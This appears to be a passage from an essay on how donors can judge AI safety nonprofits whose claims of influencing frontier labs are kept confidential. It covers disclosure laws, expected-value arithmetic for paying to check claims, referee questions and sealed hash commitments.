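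SB 53 is the most directly relevant to donors. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". So a lab can't entirely hide that it used outside testers, but the law doesn't require it to name them, list their recommendations or explain what it changed as a result. Tern's lab could comply by writing that an independent organization had tested the agent's safeguards, without revealing to Tern's donors that the organization was Tern.

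SB 53 also requires a form of redaction statement. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. But the lab writes this description and has an incentive to make the redactions sound minor, so a reviewer's statement like METR's would be a useful supplement.

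Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have independent audits from 2028. These audits could make silent exits less of a problem, because a company that falls out with one auditor would have to find another. How much donors learn will depend on how much of each audit becomes public. A certificate that a company followed its own safety framework would be far less informative than a list of the faults an auditor found.

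Under the EU code, companies should have qualified independent evaluators test the models that pose the most serious risks. A company can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. Its report to the EU's AI Office must then explain why it had no outside evaluation. If it did use evaluators, the report includes their available reports, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. That is better for evaluators than letting the lab veto publication, but the code doesn't override an NDA. The public summary can also leave out sensitive commercial information. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

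Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a lab to publish which outside recommendations it followed. A regulator may learn that Tern's report changed a release, while Tern's donors know only that outside testing took place.

### Advice that no rule covers

These rules mainly address formal testing. If a GovAI researcher comments on a lab's draft safety policy over the phone, the researcher isn't clearly a "third-party evaluator", and the lab has no model test to report. A contract could still help if the adviser signs one. An adviser who hasn't signed anything may already be free to name the lab and describe the advice, and may stay quiet mostly out of courtesy.

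SB 53 does give donors one way to look for the effects of such advice. When a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An organization that had published its recommendations earlier could point to a dated change that matched them. However, the lab doesn't have to say who suggested the change, so the organization could show that its advice came first but not that the lab acted on it.

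Labs could easily fill much of this gap. British government departments regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organizations, giving the date and a brief description of the purpose. A lab could publish a similar list of the organizations that commented on its safety framework, without revealing any of their advice. Donors could then tell which organizations had the lab's attention and which it ignored.

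## How should a donor treat a claim that stays secret?

Even with better contracts and laws, some claims will stay secret for years, and donors usually have to decide before then. They can give such a claim no weight, accept it on the word of trusted referees, or give it partial weight and pay someone to check it. The best choice depends a lot on the size of the gift.

### When the secretive charity is the better bet

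Suppose a donor is choosing between Tern, the invented nonprofit with a confidential claim to have influenced a lab, and Heron, a well-documented charity. A dollar given to Heron does 1 unit of good. A dollar given to Tern does 2 units if its claim is true, since an organization that has influenced a lab can probably do so again, and 0.4 units if the claim is false. If *p* is the chance that the claim is true, a dollar given to Tern does on average

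2*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 1.6*p*

units of good. This is more than 1 if *p* is above 37.5%, so Tern can be the better choice even if its claim is probably false.

In the earlier example, Tern's unsupported claim had a 33% chance of being true, so a dollar to Tern does about 0.93 units of good on average, and the donor should narrowly prefer Heron, where a dollar does 1. Suppose the donor could first buy a perfect check of the claim. One time in three, the check would confirm the claim, and the donor would give to Tern and get 2 units per dollar. Otherwise the donor would give to Heron and get 1. The check raises the average from 1 to 1.33 units per dollar, so giving three-quarters of the money after a check does as much good as giving all of it without one. The donor should therefore be willing to spend up to 25% of the gift on the check.

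Real checks are worth less than perfect ones because they are sometimes wrong. The table uses the two referees from the earlier example, one with independent evidence and one who had heard only Tern's account.

| Check | Most it is worth | For a $100,000 gift | For a $1,000 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 25% of the gift | $25,000 | $250 |
| Referee with independent evidence | About 11% | About $11,000 | About $110 |
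| Referee who heard only Tern's account | About 4% | About $4,000 | About $40 |

A funder with $25,000 can hire an expert for several weeks. A donor with $250 can hire one for an hour or two, and has to count their own time as well. Small donors can therefore check a confidential claim only by pooling their money. If 100 of them contribute $250 each, they have the same $25,000 as the large funder.

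A check is worth most when the donor is close to undecided. If the donor thought Tern's claim had only a 5% chance of being true, even a perfect check would be worth just under 5% of the gift, because it would rarely change the decision.

### Three policies and their typical errors

A donor who gives the claim no weight will choose Heron. This policy works best if exaggeration is common, because nobody can win the donor's money with a vague story. It also gives organizations a reason to bargain with labs for the right to publish. A donor who follows it will typically err by overlooking valuable work because it is secret.

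FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (August 2026) applies a formal version of this policy. FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, estimated how much a donation would help each of 18 AI safety proposals. It counted a project as successful only if public records showed a named outside actor taking a costly action that relied on the project's new work. For Transluce, two labs or government institutes had to document its tools in official evaluations by the end of 2028. FutureSearch forecast a 21% chance of this without the donor's money and a 31% chance with the full $1.96 million that Transluce wanted. It acknowledges that such uptake is only a proxy for impact. For example, if a lab quietly rebuilt its monitor after a warning from Tern, that would not count as a success.

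Relying on referees works best when the referee has independent evidence and no stake in the outcome. One conversation with an engineer can then guide thousands of donors, with almost no effort on their part. The typical mistake is to treat a weak endorsement as a strong one. In the example, a strong endorsement raises Tern to 71% and a weak one raises it to 43%. Both are above the break-even point, so the donor would give to Tern either way. But a further perfect check would be worth 10% of the gift after the strong endorsement and 24% after the weak one, so a donor who doesn't ask how the referee knows will probably stop checking too soon.

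Referees can also lead many donors to make the same mistake. Mowshowitz encourages donors to compare notes with people they trust, but worries that they will leave too many decisions to large institutions. He thinks people give best where they have local knowledge, partly because this avoids a cascade in which each donor copies the last.

Giving a claim partial weight and paying for a check works best when the gift is large and the claim is near the break-even point. The typical mistake with this approach is false precision. If a true claim made Tern worth 1.5 units per dollar instead of 2, the break-even probability would rise from 37.5% to about 55%, and no donor can measure value precisely enough to tell 1.5 from 2. Checking also takes up the charity's time. Mowshowitz thinks that having to keep justifying their work to funders severely damages people's productivity, so a funder should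 check only the one or two claims that could change its decision.

### Briefing a funder or a shared evaluator

The simplest check is to ask the organization for more detail. METR has invited prospective donors to request more information about its work, though its agreements with labs limit what it can share. To see anything confidential, a donor would normally need the lab's consent and have to sign its own NDA. The donor could then read a list of Tern's recommendations and the lab's responses, and talk to an employee who took part in the decision.

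This has drawbacks. The lab may choose a friendly employee. The funder can't fully explain the grant to other donors, and if it also supports groups that campaign against the lab, it has to keep what it learned out of that work. The lab may also refuse, though labs sometimes relax their terms. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had made users of its Claude Mythos Preview model sign confidentiality agreements and then loosened the restrictions in May 2026.

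A shared evaluator would reduce the number of people who need to know. It would read the private evidence on behalf of many donors and publish only a grade. Britain already does something similar for universities through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which assesses their research and its effects outside academia. The guidance for the next round, REF 2029 (2025), has several rules that an evaluator of safety organizations could copy:

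- A university may submit a confidential case study if the organization that sponsored the work agrees.
- Everyone who assesses the case has a duty of confidentiality, and the university can exclude assessors who have a conflict of interest.
- The university lists outside sources who can corroborate its claims, including up to five people, and REF audits a sample of cases.
- The research must have made enough difference that the effect would otherwise have been significantly smaller or would not have happened.

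REF 2021 also told universities to redact only the sensitive passages of a case study and publish the rest. They could withhold a whole case study only if it would lose its general meaning without the redacted parts.

An evaluator could give Tern separate grades for whether the lab acted on its advice, whether the lab would have acted anyway, and how much the change mattered. It could also notice if two organizations claimed credit for the same fix. But it shouldn't let organizations choose their strongest cases, as REF lets universities do. If Tern submitted one success and left out nine reports that labs had ignored, a high grade would mislead donors about Tern's usual results.

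The hardest part would be getting labs to cooperate. British universities have good reason to take part in the REF because the country's research funding bodies run it. But a lab loses little if Tern can't prove its success to donors, and might worry about an evaluator that holds its rivals' secrets as well as its own.

### Sealed claims

An organization that can't show its evidence to anyone yet may still be able to make a sealed claim. It writes a dated statement, publishes the statement's fingerprint now, and reveals the text later. Tern could do this in five steps.

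1. Tern writes down exactly what happened: "On February 20 we told the lab that its monitor misses split tasks, and recommended a rebuild before release." The real text would name the lab.
2. It adds a long random string. There are only a few frontier labs, so without the string somebody could guess the sentence, fingerprint each guess and look for a match.
3. It runs the text and the string through a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns them into a short code called a hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to work backward from the hash to the text.
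4. It publishes the hash somewhere that it can't alter or backdate, such as a public archive that somebody else runs.
5. When the duty of confidentiality ends, Tern publishes the text and the string. Anyone can run them through the same function and see that the hash matches.

George's *Sealed predictions* describes a free web app that automates this process. Tern shouldn't use it for confidential work, because the app sends the text to its own server and to an outside moderation service, which could break the NDA. Tern can instead compute a hash on its own computer in a few seconds.

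A sealed claim proves only that the text existed by a certain date. Tern could seal a false statement as easily as a true one. It could also seal two opposite predictions about whether the lab would delay the release, and later reveal only the correct one. To prevent this, George's app doesn't let users delete claims. Donors should ask Tern to keep a single numbered list of its sealed claims and account for every entry, including those that turned out to be wrong.

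Anthropic already uses this technique for security flaws its models have found in open-source software. As of November 2, 2026, it had published 7,349 hashes on a dashboard that tracks these flaws (Anthropic, 2026). It reveals more about each flaw as disclosure proceeds, and withdrawn entries stay on the list with a label. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so an outsider can rely on a date only if somebody else saved a copy of the list. Anthropic also warns that the 3,225 findings it sent directly to software maintainers may include false positives.

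Tern's contract may still forbid a sealed claim. The lab could argue that Tern is using confidential information, or that the announcement would reveal their relationship. When it negotiates the NDA, Tern would do best to ask for permission to publish sealed claims and for a date on which it may reveal the text. Anthropic's dashboard is a precedent, since a company that publishes thousands of hashes would struggle to argue that a hash reveals the text behind it.

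Sealed claims give only limited help to a donor who has to decide this year. They do make lying riskier, because people at the lab will eventually be able to publicly contradict the details Tern has committed to. They also suit the retrospective funding that Mowshowitz recommends, in which donors reward good work after it is done. A donor who gives to Heron now could promise to reconsider Tern once it reveals its claim, though Tern would need other money to survive until then.

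### What to ask a referee

A referee who has promised secrecy can often describe the evidence without revealing it.

| Question | A strong answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you see? | The lab's own record of the decision | Tern's summary of the decision |
| Who told you about it? | An employee who took part in the decision | Tern's director, or someone who heard it from the director |
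| What would have happened otherwise? | The lab had tested the old monitor and was about to release the agent with it | The lab was very grateful |
| What ties do you have to Tern, the lab or their funders? | None, or minor ones that the referee lists | A seat on Tern's board |
| How many similar claims have you declined to confirm? | Several | None |

The last question matters because a donor learns nothing from the endorsement of someone who endorses everything. Few referees will have kept count, but even a rough answer would help the donor guess how often this referee vouches for false claims.

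Referees may worry that describing a source will identify the person. One possible compromise is to follow REF's rules, under which universities name their contacts privately and the case study gives only each contact's organization, their position if appropriate, and the claims they can support. Tern's referee could similarly mention "a manager who approved the release" without naming the manager or the lab. If the referee won't even say whether the source worked at the lab, the donor should treat the endorsement as weak.

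### Why nobody does this full time

Larks, who reviewed AI safety organizations every year and stopped giving to MIRI over its secrecy, later said that the reviews had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work. Larks was never sure how many people they helped. Some donors said they had benefited, sometimes years later, but generally didn't say how much. The reviews were popular on the forum where Larks posted them, but so were posts that took far less effort.

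Larks was reviewing published work, but an evaluator of confidential claims would also need lawyers, secure storage and permission from each lab, and couldn't show readers most of its work. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that a few large funders supply most of the money and have shown little interest in paying for evaluation. The participant added that strong candidates often prefer working in the field directly to evaluating it, and that people in such a friendly field may be reluctant to criticize one another.

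Two attempts at shared evaluation show the limits of a public approach. In 2025 *GiveWell for AI safety* reported on a week-long attempt to compare safety nonprofits. After about 20 hours, its author had found six organizations that worked on the safety of superintelligent systems and were seeking donations, but was unsure how to rank them. The author suggested letting experts comment anonymously, with some feedback visible only to donors, which could also suit confidential claims. In 2026 *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a public database of AI safety projects with reviewers' opinions. It noted that experienced grantmakers' views stay in private conversations that new funders never hear. But its first $1 million grant round was to make every application and review public, so Tern couldn't have submitted its secret evidence.

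Paying for an evaluator would probably be easier than finding people whom both labs and donors trust and persuading the labs to let them in. Suppose an evaluator cost $400,000 a year and its checks were as good as the independent referee's. With each check worth 11% of the gift, the evaluator would pay for itself if it guided about $3.6 million a year in donations as finely balanced as the one in the example. That is a small share of what AI safety grantmakers direct each year.

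### Advice for small donors

A small donor should usually choose between organizations on their public records and ignore a confidential claim that nobody has vouched for. Mowshowitz advises small donors to do only as much checking as is worth their time. For a $1,000 gift, that is about one email asking whether a contract forbids the organization from answering, and when the contract expires.

If a referee vouches for the claim, it makes sense to ask how they know. In the example, even the weaker referee's endorsement makes Tern a slightly better choice than Heron, at 1.09 units per dollar. But that advantage disappears if a true claim is worth 1.8 units instead of 2, so a donor who still prefers Heron isn't making a serious mistake.

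Donors who want someone to check a confidential claim can give through a managed fund, preferably one that explains how it handles confidential evidence. They could also enter a donor lottery, in which each person who puts in $1,000 might have a 1% chance of deciding where $100,000 goes. Only the winner needs to do the research. *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* objects that lotteries are counterintuitive and hard to explain to casual donors, and prefers managed funds. Fund staff can also build relationships with labs over several years, which helps when claims are confidential. A lottery winner could afford to have a claim checked, but might not know anyone able to check it.

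A donor who has seen Tern's work firsthand is an exception. Mowshowitz points out that the opportunities easiest for everyone to judge are probably already funded, so people with unusual knowledge can do the most good by acting on it.

### Advice for large funders

A funder considering a grant of $100,000 or more should expect to pay to have confidential claims checked, and should tell applicants what evidence it will accept. It could offer to sign an NDA, and could also pay for a lawyer to help the applicant ask the lab for permission to disclose. It shouldn't reject an applicant just because the lab refused, since the applicant doesn't control that decision.

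Large funders should also set aside part of their checking budget for applicants like Plover, who have no friends at the foundation.

After checking a claim, the funder can help others by publishing as much of its verdict as the agreement allows. For example, it could write, "We spoke to a lab employee who took part in the decision, and we think the change would probably not have happened otherwise." This reveals no technical secrets and saves other funders from repeating the work.

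### Advice for lab employees who give

Lab employees may soon be among the field's largest donors. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven cofounders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities are already talking to AI employees who may have money to donate.

Some of these employees know whether an outside organization changed their lab's plans, so they can judge a claim that no other donor can check. But they see only their own lab, and if they own shares in it, they have a financial reason to prefer organizations that are gentle with it.

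Mowshowitz especially recommends that lab employees compare notes with people they trust. Given the dismissals at OpenAI, they would be wise to discuss only public information in those conversations. Before basing a gift on confidential information, they should ask a lawyer whether their contract restricts using it as well as sharing it.

Money from lab employees can also compromise the organization that receives it. METR was once open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding, but it now declines all gifts from lab employees. An employee who wants to support evaluators may have to find groups with different rules, or fund research that doesn't involve judging labs.

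Giving through an independent fund avoids some of these problems, provided the employee has no say in its grants. According to Mowshowitz, Jaan Tallinn created SFF largely so that he could honestly tell people the decisions were out of his hands, and wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he met was trying to raise money. But the fund's staff won't know what a lab employee knows about Tern, and the employee usually can't tell them.
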